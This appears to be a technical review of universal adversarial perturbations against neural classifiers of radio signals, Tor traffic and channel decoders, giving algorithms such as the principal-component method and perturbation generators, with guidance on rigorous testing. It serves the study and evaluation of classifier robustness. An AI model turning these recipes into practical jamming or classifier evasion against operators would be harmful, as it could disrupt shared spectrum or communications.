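# Universal adversarial perturbations against neural classifiers of radio signals and network traffic

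## The classifiers, the perturbation and the terms of a test

A universal adversarial perturbation is a small disturbance that makes a neural network misclassify most of the inputs it is added to. It is computed once, without knowledge of the specific input it will be added to. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed that adding one faint pattern to almost any photograph changed the label an image classifier gave it. Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, then computed a universal perturbation for a network that identifies radio signals. Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr (2020), in *Blind Adversarial Network Perturbations*, did the same for networks that analyse encrypted internet traffic.

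Universality has a practical importance for radio signals and network traffic that it mostly lacks for photographs. Anyone with an antenna can add a signal to the air, and whoever runs a relay can delay or pad the packets that pass through it, but neither knows beforehand which input the perturbation will affect. A universal perturbation avoids this problem because it works on most inputs. A classifier's measured accuracy under perturbation means little unless it is reported with the accuracy on unperturbed inputs and an account of what the perturbing party (whoever adds the perturbation) could know and what resources it could use.

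### Classifying radio signals

A transmitter puts data on a radio wave by changing the wave's amplitude, frequency or phase according to a fixed rule called a modulation scheme. A receiver recovers these changes by comparing the incoming wave, at regular intervals, with two reference waves a quarter of a cycle apart. Each comparison gives a pair of numbers called an I/Q sample, made up of the in-phase value I and the quadrature value Q. When the pair is plotted as a point in a plane, its distance from the origin gives the amplitude and its angle gives the phase. In QPSK, a common digital scheme, the phase takes one of four values, so each value encodes two bits.

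Modulation classification means deciding from the received samples alone which modulation scheme the transmitter uses. *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks* (O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy, 2016) addresses its use by radios that share spectrum, which need to recognise their neighbours to avoid interfering with them. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems* (Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues, 2021) also lists fault detection and the military uses of intercepting and jamming enemy signals. Engineers long classified modulation with hand-designed statistics. These are hard to derive for real channels, where, in addition to noise, oscillators and sample clocks drift, and reflections from buildings and vehicles arrive late and overlap. O'Shea and colleagues therefore trained convolutional networks, which slide small filters along the input, directly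 on the I/Q samples. At a low signal-to-noise ratio (SNR, the power of the signal over that of the noise, in decibels), their best network did as well as the hand-designed statistics did at an SNR 2.5 to 5 dB higher.

Sadeghi and Larsson, like Bahramali and colleagues, ran their modulation experiments on RML2016.10a, a public data set that O'Shea helped to make. It holds 220,000 labelled examples, 1,000 for each combination of 11 modulation schemes (eight digital, three analogue) and 20 SNR levels, from −20 to 18 dB in steps of 2 dB. Half the examples are for training and half for testing. Each example is a window of 128 I/Q pairs, so the network receives 256 values. At the sample rate that O'Shea and colleagues assumed, a window lasts only about 128 microseconds and covers 8 to 16 symbols.

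All of this comes from simulation. O'Shea and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that radio signals are synthetic to begin with, that a simulator can produce them exactly as a real transmitter does, and that engineers understand channel effects fairly well. This argument seems reasonable for the signal, but it does not cover the perturbation, which a second antenna sends through its own channel. The data set does not include that channel.

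VT-CNN2, the network that goes with the data set, is small by present standards. It has two convolutional layers, with 256 and 80 filters, followed by a layer of 256 neurons and an output layer with one value for each scheme, the highest of which decides the label. It makes many mistakes even without a perturbation, and no network could avoid some of them. The eight phases of 8PSK include the four of QPSK, so a short stretch of one can look exactly like the other. When an analogue voice signal reaches a pause in speech, only the carrier remains, whether the scheme is wideband FM or AM. O'Shea and colleagues reported 87.4% accuracy over all noise levels of a slightly different data set, whereas Bahramali and colleagues, who tested only the 10 dB part of RML2016.10a, started from about 69%. A perturbation that brought the latter network down to 45% would have lowered its accuracy by 24 points,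 and random guessing among 11 schemes would still score 9%.

Modulation classifiers were still a common test bed in 2025. *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (2025) and *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) both try to make them withstand perturbations. Other researchers have applied universal perturbations to related tasks. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) uses them against networks that recognise an individual device by the small imperfections of its transmitter. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) uses them against neural decoders, which recover the transmitted message from a noisy signal. These are laboratory studies, not reports on equipment in service. In *Secure Communications, Sensing, and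 Computing Towards Next-Generation Networks*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe integrating AI as a central trend of 6G, the mobile networks that industry is preparing for about 2030. The International Telecommunication Union's framework for 6G includes "artificial intelligence and communication" among its six usage scenarios.

### Classifying encrypted traffic

Encryption hides the contents of packets but not their number, direction, size or spacing in time. The traffic classifiers relevant here were all built to work on Tor, an anonymity network that passes each connection through a chain of volunteer-run relays so that no single relay knows both the user and the destination. Tor sends data in cells of 512 bytes, which removes most of the information in packet sizes. Its relays do not disguise timing, because delaying packets would slow browsing.

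Website fingerprinting means inferring from this pattern which site a user is visiting. The observer sits between the user and the first relay, as an internet provider does, and only records traffic. The observer first visits the sites of interest many times, trains a classifier on the recorded packet sequences (traces), and then applies it to the user's connection. *Deep Fingerprinting* (Sirinam and Juarez, 2018) uses a convolutional network whose only input is direction. Each trace becomes a row of 5,000 values, with +1 for an outgoing cell and −1 for an incoming one. Shorter traces are padded with zeros, and longer ones are truncated. Including packet lengths brought no noticeable gain. On 95 sites with 1,000 visits each, the network identified the correct site 98.3% of the time.

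*Var-CNN* (Bhat, Lu and colleagues, 2018) uses more inputs than Deep Fingerprinting: packet directions, the time gaps between packets, and totals such as the number of packets and the length of the visit. It reached 98.8% on 900 sites. Delaying packets without changing their order cannot affect Deep Fingerprinting, which does not use timing, but both delays and extra packets can affect Var-CNN.

Both percentages come from a closed world, in which the user visits only sites that the classifier has trained on. In an open world, most sites are new to the classifier. Sirinam and Juarez also tested this case, with 20,000 sites outside the monitored set, and report a precision of 0.99 (almost every alarm was right) and a recall of 0.94 (the classifier caught 94% of visits to monitored sites). Even this test leaves out many problems an observer could face, which Bhat and colleagues list: pages change,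 browser versions differ, users open several tabs or play music in the background, and nobody knows which sites Tor users visit, because collecting that data would violate their privacy. A closed-world score is therefore closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of performance in the field.

In flow correlation, an observer at both ends of Tor records the connections entering and leaving it and tries to match each entry to its exit. Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr (2018), in *DeepCorr*, trained a convolutional network for this. Its input is a pair of flows in eight rows: for each flow, the gaps between packets and the packet sizes, upstream and downstream separately, over the first 300 packets. It outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the observer declares a match when this exceeds a chosen threshold. The network can be used on websites and relays that were not in its training data, since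 it learns how Tor's congestion distorts a flow. With about 900 packets per flow, DeepCorr paired 96% of flows correctly, against 4% for RAPTOR, the best earlier system. The match scores began to fall after about three weeks, so the observer would have to retrain the network roughly every month.

With 300 packets per flow and a threshold that gave a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, DeepCorr found about 80% of the true pairs. But the test set held about 25,000 connections, and comparing every entry with every exit makes about 625 million false pairs. At that rate, DeepCorr would report about 625,000 false matches and 20,000 true ones. To act on the matches, an observer needs a much stricter threshold, and a perturbation that lowers the scores of true pairs only moderately could push many of them below it.

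*Local Order Matters* (2026) proposes a convolutional network for fingerprinting that is light enough to train without a graphics processor, and tests it in a closed world on traffic disguised by a single padding scheme. *SCSM* (2026) proposes a foundation model for the same task, a network meant to transfer between settings without being retrained for each. The doubts about realism have become a research subject themselves, as the title of *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (2026) suggests.

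### From one input to all of them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, in a direction chosen so that the network gets it wrong. Sadeghi and Larsson define the perturbation for an input $x$ as the smallest vector $r_x$ for which the network's label for $x + r_x$ differs from its label for $x$. They measure size by the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of squares, because for a radio signal this accounts for power. Finding the smallest such vector exactly is impractical, and the fast gradient method is the usual cheap approximation. It starts from the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that says how far the output of a network with weights $\theta$ lies from the correct label $y$. Training lowers the loss by adjusting $\theta$. The fast gradient method leaves $\theta$ alone and raises the loss by adjusting $x$:

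$$r_x = \alpha \, \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the rate at which the loss changes with each input value, and $\alpha$ sets the power of the perturbation. To push the network towards a particular wrong label, an attacker replaces $y$ with that label and reverses the sign. The method treats the loss as linear around $x$, which makes it fast but coarse. It has an advantage over random noise because noise spreads its power over all 256 directions of a radio input, most of which hardly affect the label, while the gradient method puts all its power in the direction in which the loss increases fastest.

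The formula requires $x$, however, which the perturbing party does not have. A jammer would have to receive the signal, compute the gradient and transmit, and by then the samples it meant to disturb would have reached the receiver. To compute a perturbation for a whole connection, a Tor relay would have to hold back packets until it had seen them all, which defeats the purpose of a network designed for low delay. In their work on blind perturbations, Nasr and colleagues therefore reject earlier schemes such as Mockingbird, which disguises website traces but needs to know the trace in advance.

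A universal perturbation does away with the dependence on $x$. In the definition of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, $\hat{k}(x)$ is the label a classifier gives to $x$, and $\mu$ is the distribution from which inputs come. A vector $v$ is universal if it meets two conditions:

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr_{x \sim \mu}\big(\hat{k}(x+v) \ne \hat{k}(x)\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

The first condition limits the size of $v$ to at most $\xi$. The second requires the fooling rate, which is the share of all inputs whose label $v$ changes, to be at least $1-\delta$. Universality is therefore a matter of degree, and a claim that a perturbation is universal needs to state both $\xi$ and $\delta$.

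Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed $v$ from 10,000 photographs and capped its norm at 2,000, where a typical photograph has a norm of about 50,000. On images not used in the computation, it changed between 82% and 90% of the labels, depending on the network. Random vectors of the same length changed 10% on the one network for which they were tried. The researchers attribute the difference to the shape of the boundaries between classes. The shortest paths from images across their nearest boundaries are strongly correlated from one image to the next, and most of them lie in a subspace with few dimensions. Even a random vector drawn from that subspace changed the labels of 38% of images. The methods for radio signals and for traffic also look for a direction that many inputs share.

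Under this definition, a perturbation succeeds when it changes the label, whether or not the original label was right. Nasr and colleagues instead count all labels that are wrong after the perturbation, including those that were wrong before, which makes studies harder to compare. The two counts nearly agree for Deep Fingerprinting, which has an error rate below 2%, but they differ for a radio classifier that is right 69% of the time. By Nasr and colleagues' count, a perturbation of zero power would succeed on 31% of that classifier's inputs.

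### Who attacks and who defends

In the radio literature, the attacker is whoever perturbs the signal, typically a hostile transmitter, and the defender is whoever runs the classifier. The traffic literature reverses these terms. It calls the classifier the "attack", because classifying traffic invades someone's privacy, and calls padding the "defence". When Sirinam and Juarez report that their attack attains over 90% against a defence called WTF-PAD, they mean that the classifier is still over 90% accurate despite the padding. *Blind Adversarial Network Perturbations* mixes the two vocabularies. Its "adversary" is whoever wants to defeat the classifier, and its leading example is a benign Tor relay that protects its users.

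The technique does not determine who is in the right. Flow correlation can unmask a dissident or trace a criminal who hides behind a chain of hijacked machines. A transmitter that confuses a modulation classifier may be sabotaging a shared band or hiding from a hostile army. This report therefore refers to the two sides as the perturbing party and the operator, who runs the classifier and wants it to stay accurate. "Defence" always refers to something the operator does. "Traffic shaping" means padding, delaying or adding packets to hide what a connection carries.

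### What a test has to fix

The perturbing party is assumed not to know the input. How much it knows about the model is a separate choice, and authors sometimes confuse the two. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* presents universal perturbations as the option for someone who does not know the classifier's architecture and parameters, but the universal algorithm needs a network to work on as much as the fast gradient method does. In a white-box test, that network is the operator's own. In a black-box test, the perturbing party trains a stand-in, called a surrogate model, computes the perturbation on it, and hopes that the perturbation also works on the operator's network. That paper uses a surrogate in this way too. White-box results give the operator a worst case, while black-box results depend on how closely the surrogate resembles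 the target, so one surrogate that fails proves little.

Tests usually make a generous assumption about the training data available to the perturbing party. Nasr and colleagues let that party draw examples from the same distribution as the classifier's training set. This is reasonable for websites, since anyone can visit them. For radio, it requires recordings of the same kinds of signal under similar channel conditions, which may be harder to get outside a shared benchmark.

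A radio perturbation must also line up with the signal, in time and in phase. The plain calculation assumes that the first value of the perturbation meets the first value of the window. An unsynchronised transmitter cannot arrange this, so Sadeghi and Larsson also tested perturbations shifted by random amounts. Phase is the subtler difficulty. The perturbation and the signal travel from different places, and the perturbation arrives turned by an unknown angle $\theta$ in the I/Q plane. Bahramali and colleagues model this by rotating every pair by the same random angle:

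$$I' = I\cos\theta - Q\sin\theta, \qquad Q' = Q\cos\theta + I\sin\theta$$

A half-turn phase rotation reverses the sign of both the in-phase and quadrature values, so a perturbation meant to raise the classifier's loss would, to a first approximation, lower it. A radio test that omits this rotation assumes control over phase that an attacker would hardly have in practice. A relay that perturbs network traffic can align its perturbation more easily, because it sees the connection open and can count packets from the first one.

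An untargeted perturbation aims for any wrong label, while a targeted one aims for a particular label. Nasr and colleagues apply the same distinction to the inputs, since the perturbing party may want to affect only one class, such as visits to a single website. This gives four combinations. For the targeted cases, they report only the easiest and hardest classes. The easiest is more relevant to an operator, because a perturbing party with a free choice would pick it. Flow correlation has only two possible answers, match or no match, so the natural measure is the change in the true-positive and false-positive rates.

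The budget matters as much as any of this. For radio, Sadeghi and Larsson introduced two ratios: PSR, the power of the perturbation over that of the signal, and PNR, its power over that of the noise. In decibels the ratios add:

$$\mathrm{PNR} = \mathrm{PSR} + \mathrm{SNR}$$

At an SNR of 10 dB and a PSR of −10 dB, a signal with power 1 has noise of power 0.1 and a perturbation of power 0.1. The perturbation is as strong as the noise, so the PNR is 0 dB. Sadeghi and Larsson treat perturbations up to that level as more or less imperceptible because they do not rise above the noise. This slightly overstates how hidden they are. At 0 dB, the perturbation and noise together have twice the power of the noise alone, and an operator who knows the usual noise level could measure the 3 dB rise. The PSR also needs to be reported with the SNR, because the same PSR of −10 dB gives different PNRs at different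 SNRs. At an SNR of 0 dB, the PNR is −10 dB and the perturbation is well hidden. At an SNR of 18 dB, the PNR is 8 dB and the perturbation is about six times as strong as the noise.

Network traffic has no signal power, so the perturbation budget is measured as overhead, meaning added delay and extra bytes or packets as a share of the original traffic. Ordinary traffic-shaping defences show that protection does not rise in proportion to overhead. In the closed-world tests of Sirinam and Juarez, Tamaraw held the Deep Fingerprinting classifier to 11.8% accuracy, but it needed 328% more bandwidth and made loading far slower. WTF-PAD used 64% more bandwidth, added no delay and left accuracy at 90.7%. Walkie-Talkie needed about a third more bandwidth and loading time, and reduced accuracy to 49.7%.

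Any disturbance, designed or not, does some harm to a classifier's accuracy, so a test needs a baseline. For radio, this is random noise of equal power, and Sadeghi and Larsson use Gaussian jamming. In the worked case, such noise would simply lower the SNR from 10 to 7 dB, and only the accuracy lost beyond what the noise causes is due to the perturbation's design. For traffic, the baseline would be dummy packets or delays placed at random, at equal overhead. Comparing a perturbation with established shaping schemes, as Nasr and colleagues do, is also useful, but it tests whether the perturbation achieves more for its overhead than those schemes do.

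The three studies that founded the field differ on several of these points:

| | Sadeghi and Larsson, radio | Nasr and colleagues, traffic | Bahramali and colleagues, radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | known, or a surrogate | known, or a surrogate | known, or a surrogate |
| Alignment | random shifts in time | by packet position | random rotation in phase |
| Aim | any wrong label | any or a chosen label, from any or a chosen class | any wrong label |
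| Budget | PSR | delay, bytes, added packets | power cap, stated as PSR |
| Compared with | Gaussian noise of equal power; the image algorithm | traffic shaping schemes | a single universal perturbation |

A test should also state what the operator knows about the perturbation, which many experiments leave implicit. Sirinam and Juarez trained the classifier they tested against WTF-PAD on traffic that already contained its padding. Without such retraining, a test measures how a perturbation performs against an operator who has never seen it and does not respond to it. That is realistic when the perturbation is first used, but reusing the same perturbation gives the operator many examples to learn from.

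## Computing one perturbation for every radio signal

Whoever computes a universal perturbation collects sample inputs in advance, finds a change to each one that would make the classifier mislabel it, and combines these changes into a single vector. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues add the changes up one at a time, while Sadeghi and Larsson extract the direction the changes have in common.

### The iterative method

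The iterative method starts from $v = 0$ and goes through the sample inputs in order. If adding $v$ already changes the label of $x_i$, it moves on to the next input. Otherwise it computes the smallest extra vector $\Delta v_i$ that carries $x_i + v$ across a class boundary, and updates

$$v \leftarrow \mathcal{P}_{\xi}(v + \Delta v_i)$$

where $\mathcal{P}_{\xi}$ enforces the size limit. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, this means shrinking $v$ to length $\xi$ whenever it has grown longer. The method makes further passes through the samples until $v$ changes the labels of the desired share of them. If $\xi$ is too small for that share, the loop never ends, so a tester should cap the number of passes.

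The method computes each correction at $x_i + v$, so each one takes account of all the earlier ones. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that, on one image network, the iterative vector changed 85% of labels, while the plain sum of the separate perturbations, scaled to a comparable length, changed far fewer. The vector also depends on the order of the samples. Five vectors computed from different shufflings of the same images were almost perpendicular, with normalised inner products of at most 0.1, so a classifier that withstands one may fail on another.

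Most of the computing time goes into the corrections. Sadeghi and Larsson's procedure for radio inputs could supply them. For each of the 11 possible labels, it uses bisection to find the shortest step along the gradient towards that label that causes an error, then keeps the shortest of these steps. When they applied it directly to known inputs, VT-CNN2 misclassified every signal at a PNR of 0 dB, at all three SNR levels they tried. No blind perturbation did as well, so the difference shows how much the attacker loses by not knowing the input.

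### The principal-component method

Sadeghi and Larsson's universal method computes one gradient per input and has no loop:

1. For each of $N$ sample inputs, compute the gradient of the loss and divide it by its own length. This gives a unit vector $g_i$, the direction in which the loss on $x_i$ rises fastest.
2. Stack these vectors as the rows of a matrix $G$ with $N$ rows and 256 columns.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition $G = U \Sigma V^{T}$ and take the first column of $V$, called $v_1$.
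4. Multiply $v_1$ by the largest length that the power limit allows: $r = p_{\max} v_1$.

At a PSR of −10 dB, the perturbation has a tenth of the signal's power, so $p_{\max}$ is $\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 0.32, times the length of the signal vector. Normalising in the first step stops a few inputs with very steep losses from dominating the result.

The vector $v_1$ is the unit vector that maximises

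$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} (g_i \cdot v)^2$$

Each inner product $g_i \cdot v$ is the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the best direction for input $i$. To a first approximation, the perturbation raises the loss on that input if the cosine is positive and lowers it if the cosine is negative. However, the sum squares each cosine, so −0.8 counts as much as 0.8.

A two-dimensional example shows the consequence. Suppose three inputs have the unit gradients (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). The method returns the direction (1, 0), whose cosines with the three are 1, 0.8 and 0.8, so the perturbation raises the loss on all three inputs. If the third gradient were instead its opposite, (−0.8, 0.6), the squared cosines would not change and the method would again return (1, 0), but this direction would lower the loss on the third input. The mean gradient would change, becoming (0.64, 0.77)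 when scaled to unit length.

| Direction, after the replacement | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component, (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.80 | −0.80 | 1.00 |
| The same, sign reversed, (−1, 0) | −1.00 | −0.80 | 0.80 | −1.00 |
| Mean gradient, (0.64, 0.77) | 0.64 | 0.97 | −0.05 | 1.56 |

The mean gradient has the largest sum, but that does not settle which direction causes the most errors. If an input changes its label only when the cosine is at least 0.7, the principal component fools two inputs and the mean gradient fools one. With its sign reversed, the principal component also fools only one. Software for singular value decomposition returns $v_1$ or $-v_1$ arbitrarily, and step 4 uses whichever it gets. A tester should therefore run both signs and the mean gradient, on inputs that did not go into the computation, and report the one that does the most damage.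 (Over the air, an unknown phase shift can take the choice of sign away again.)

The method is named after principal component analysis, but standard routines for that analysis subtract the mean from the data first, and the decomposition above does not. With the original three gradients, subtracting the mean removes exactly the part they share. The routine then returns (0, 1), which has no effect on the first input and pushes the other two in opposite directions. A test that used such a routine by mistake could make a fragile classifier look robust.

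*Universal Adversarial Directions* (Choi and Farnia, 2022) explains which problems the mean gradient and the top principal component solve. If the loss is treated as linear, the mean gradient is the best fixed vector for raising the average loss. The top principal component approximately solves an easier problem, in which whoever adds the perturbation may choose its sign and size separately for each input. (Choi and Farnia do not normalise the gradients.) Someone who cannot see the input cannot make that choice, so by this argument the mean gradient should work better.

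Their experiments on images showed the opposite. They limited the perturbation to 10% of the average length of an image, a PSR of −20 dB. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a ResNet-18 network was 92.4% accurate without perturbation. Gradient ascent on the average loss, which begins with the mean gradient and then refines it, reduced accuracy to 44.7%. The principal component, applied with the same sign and size to every image, reduced it to 15.5%. The linear approximation evidently leaves out something important, at least for image networks. It is not known whether radio classifiers behave the same way, but a tester can easily find out by running both methods.

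### What the 2018 experiments found

Sadeghi and Larsson tested the method on VT-CNN2. At a PSR of −10 dB, the universal perturbation cut the network's accuracy by about half. Gaussian noise of the same power reduced accuracy far less, so most of the loss came from the perturbation's direction. At an SNR of 10 dB, a perturbation with this PSR is as powerful as the noise. At that level, the input-specific method had made the network misclassify every signal.

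The new method also lowered accuracy more than the iterative one and was much faster. With 50 sample inputs at an SNR of 10 dB, it took 0.3 seconds on a graphics processor at every power level. The iterative method took 20.5 seconds at a PSR of −10 dB and 30.5 seconds at −20 dB, presumably because a weaker perturbation fools fewer samples on each pass and leaves more corrections to compute. Both methods were fast enough for a perturbing party in 2018, since the computation happens before transmission. Speed matters more to the operator, who can repeat a test of less than a second for every SNR level and every version of the classifier.

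The singular-vector method's advantage in accuracy may not hold in general. In *Universalization of any adversarial attack using very few test examples*, Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam (2020) applied it to photographs and compared it with the iterative method on the same 64 images. At the largest perturbation size tested, the singular vector of the gradients changed 34% of the labels of a network called VGG16, and the iterative vector changed 36%. Using 128 or 1,024 images did not improve the singular vector. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did improve the iterative method with more data, changing just over 30% of one network's labels with 500 images and about 80% with 10,000. The iterative method is therefore also worth trying when thousands of recordings are available, even if it does worse with 50.

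Sadeghi and Larsson also tested a perturbation made without access to the target classifier, VT-CNN2, and without synchronisation to the signal. They computed it on a surrogate, a fully connected network with five hidden layers, and shifted it by a random number of positions before adding it to the signal. The shift was circular, so values pushed off one end came back at the other. This is a reasonable model of a transmitter that repeats its perturbation without pause, because a receiver that starts its window at an arbitrary sample then receives a circular shift of the pattern. The perturbation was nearly as harmful as the synchronised one computed on VT-CNN2 itself. They call this ability to work when shifted "shift invariance".

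They do not explain this result, but there are two plausible reasons. Convolutional filters respond to a pattern in much the same way wherever it occurs. The perturbation may also consist largely of a few frequencies, and shifting a single-frequency pattern changes only its phase. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) studies how sensitive image networks are to such perturbations. If the second explanation is right, the experiment is also relevant to the problem of sign, because shifting a single-frequency pattern by half a period turns it into its negative. The random shifts would then have included many reversals, and they did little to weaken the perturbation. A tester can check the second explanation by computing the perturbation's spectrum.

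*Radio Signal Classification by Adversarially Robust Quantum Machine Learning* (2023) later used the same method, stacking gradients and taking the first component as the direction of its universal perturbation.

### Why one direction can serve many signals

The smallest perturbation that changes an input's label is perpendicular to the class boundary. If the boundaries near different inputs had unrelated orientations, no single vector could do much better than random noise. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that a random vector must be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the smallest perturbation to change a label, where $d$ is the number of input values. A radio input has 256 values, so noise must have about 16 times the amplitude of the smallest perturbation, or 24 dB more power.

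Boundaries do share directions, and Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, calculated how much this helps. If the boundaries are locally flat and their normal vectors lie in an $m$-dimensional subspace, a perturbation in a single direction can fool the classifier on most inputs with a length proportional to $\sqrt{m}$ instead of $\sqrt{d}$. For a linear classifier with 11 classes, $m$ is at most 10. Ignoring constant factors, the extra power needed when the input is unknown then falls from 24 dB to 10 dB. In deep networks $m$ is usually larger than the number of classes, so the flat model predicts longer perturbations than those that succeed in practice.

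Curvature explains much of the difference. Along some directions, the boundaries around many inputs curve towards the input, so a short step either way makes the label wrong. Using 100 images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found a subspace of such directions for a small network trained on CIFAR-10. Random vectors from it changed nearly 85% of labels, about as many as the iterative method did with at least 2,000 images. This curvature could also explain why the principal component worked so well in Choi and Farnia's tests, because the sign matters less where the boundary curves in on both sides.

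When decision boundaries are flat, the sign of a perturbation still limits how many inputs it can fool. In a linear classifier with two classes, all gradients lie on one line, but those of the two classes point in opposite directions. If the classes are equally common, a fixed vector therefore fools at most half the inputs, even though either the vector or its negative would fool each one. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), which rigorously explains why the top singular direction works, avoids this conflict by drawing all its inputs from one side of the boundary.

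How closely the gradients agree is easy to measure. The quantity is $\lambda$, the average of the squared cosines between $v_1$ and the gradients, which is 0.76 in both versions of the example above. Kamath and colleagues turn it into a guarantee. Suppose input-specific perturbations no longer than $\varepsilon$ fool a share $F$ of inputs. Then, for any $c$ between 0 and 1, a vector of length $\varepsilon / c$ along $v_1$ fools at least

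$$F - \frac{1 - \lambda}{1 - c^2}$$

With $\lambda = 0.95$ and $c = 0.5$, the universal vector needs twice the length, which is 6 dB more power, and loses at most 7 percentage points. With $\lambda = 0.76$, it could lose 32. The proof assumes that any step past the flat approximation of the boundary changes the label. It shows only that one of the two signs works for each input, so the guarantee applies to a party that can choose the sign for each input. For the two-class linear classifier, $\lambda$ is 1 and the formula gives no loss, though a fixed vector can lose half.

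The sample size affects $\lambda$ as well. Fifty gradients span at most 50 dimensions, so $\lambda$ comes out at 0.02 or more even if they have nothing in common, whereas the true average for unrelated directions in 256 dimensions is 0.004. A tester should compute it on new inputs. The direction itself is reliable only if the first component clearly exceeds the second. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* proves a bound on the error. To keep the angle between the estimated direction and the true one to at most $\varphi$, it is enough to use

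$$N = \frac{32\,L^4 \ln(4n/\eta)}{\Delta^2 \sin^2\varphi}$$

inputs, where $L$ is the largest gradient length, $\Delta$ the gap between the two largest eigenvalues, $n$ the number of input values and $\eta$ the accepted probability of failure. For unit gradients of radio inputs, a gap of 0.5 and a failure probability of 5%, it takes about 5,100 inputs to guarantee an angle below 30 degrees. With 50 inputs, the bound guarantees nothing. The 2018 result shows that 50 can be enough in practice, but theory does not promise it.

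Different directions may also fool a classifier with different boundaries. Choi and Farnia found that the vectors gradient ascent produced for six image networks were almost perpendicular to one another. On networks other than the one they were computed on, these vectors had fooling rates of 11% to 64%. Principal components had rates of 45% to 80%, which is consistent with the surrogate's success in the radio experiment. If the perturbing party always adds the same vector of either kind, an operator who learns it, for instance by measuring it on pilot signals, can subtract it.

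### Neural channel decoders in 2026

*On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* applies the two approaches to a different radio task, channel decoding. A transmitter protects a message of $k$ bits by encoding it as a longer word of $n$ bits, which it sends as a series of values +1 and −1. The receiver gets noisy versions of these values, and its decoder has to recover the word from them. The study tests ECCT and CrossMPT, two decoders built on transformers (the architecture behind language models), with two families of codes, Polar and LDPC.

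The study computes two universal perturbations. UAP-Grad comes from gradient ascent on the average loss, and UAP-PCA is the top principal component of the unnormalised gradients. Decoders contain abrupt steps, such as reducing each received value to its sign, which make gradients unstable. The study therefore smooths the loss by averaging it over small random disturbances of the input, then differentiates the average.

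The table gives the average number of words per decoding failure at an SNR of 6 dB (measured per message bit), so lower numbers mean more harm:

| Decoder and code ($n$, $k$) | No perturbation | Random vector | UAP-Grad | UAP-PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCT, Polar (64, 48) | 2,200 | 1,700 | 360 | 150 |
| CrossMPT, Polar (64, 48) | 4,800 | 2,800 | 570 | 240 |
| CrossMPT, LDPC (49, 24) | 50,000 | 9,800 | 640 | 340 |
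| CrossMPT, LDPC (121, 60) | 17,000 | 3,800 | 510 | 190 |

UAP-PCA did more harm than UAP-Grad in all 24 combinations of decoder, code and SNR. The differences were much smaller at 4 dB, where noise alone causes many failures. For CrossMPT on the (49, 24) code, the figures at 4 dB were 89, 77, 40 and 35. A universal perturbation computed on ECCT for the (121, 60) code also worked on CrossMPT, which then failed once in 880 words at 6 dB. The failure rate of the sum-product algorithm, a conventional decoder, rose only from one in 15,000 words to one in 11,000.

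The size of these effects does not fit the stated budget, however. The study limits the perturbation to 0.001 times the length of the received vector and describes this as a thousandth of the signal energy. Energy goes with the square of length, so the limit is really a millionth, or −60 dB. Gaussian noise also puts a ceiling on what a fixed vector can do. If any decoder fails with probability $p$, adding a vector of length $s$ can raise this to at most

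$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) + s/\sigma\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. For CrossMPT on the (49, 24) code at 6 dB, $\sigma$ is about 0.51 and $s$ about 0.008, which allows the failure rate to rise by about 7%. The reported rise is 78-fold for UAP-Grad and 147-fold for UAP-PCA. Even if the limit was a thousandth of the energy, the ceiling would be one failure in about 6,700 words, a tenth of the rate reported for UAP-Grad.

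Either the perturbations were larger than stated, or they were added somewhere other than the channel output. The ranking of the two methods could still hold after a correction, since both ran under the same limit. The absolute figures cannot be used to judge a decoder until someone reproduces them with a measured PSR.

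## Training a generator of many perturbations

An operator can measure a perturbation that never changes. The transmitter sends a pilot signal, whose samples the receiver knows in advance, and the operator subtracts it from the received signal. The remainder is the perturbation plus noise. Averaging the remainders of $N$ pilots preserves the perturbation and divides the noise power by $N$. If the perturbation has a tenth of the noise's power (a PNR of −10 dB), averaging over 100 pilots reduces the noise to 10 dB below the perturbation. The operator can then subtract this estimate of the perturbation from later signals or use it to train the classifier. If the perturbation's phase drifts between pilots, the operator has to align the remainders before averaging them.

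Bahramali and colleagues therefore replaced the single vector with a perturbation generator, a neural network that turns a list of random numbers, called the trigger, into a perturbation. Each new trigger gives a new perturbation, and all of them are universal because the generator never receives the signal. Nasr and colleagues had already used such a generator on network traffic.

### The objective

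Let $f$ be the classifier, $\mathcal{D}$ the signals that the perturbing party has collected, noise included, and $l$ the loss. The best single vector $\delta$ solves

$$\max_{\delta} \sum_{y \in \mathcal{D}} l\big(f(y+\delta),\, f(y)\big)$$

The generator $G$ with trigger $z$ solves the same problem averaged over triggers:

$$\max_{G} \; \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\sum_{y \in \mathcal{D}} l\big(f(y+G(z)),\, f(y)\big)\Big]$$

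The loss compares the classifier's output on the perturbed signal with its output on the original signal. Whoever trains the generator therefore needs recordings but not their correct labels. However, training also rewards changing outputs that were already wrong, which sometimes makes them right.

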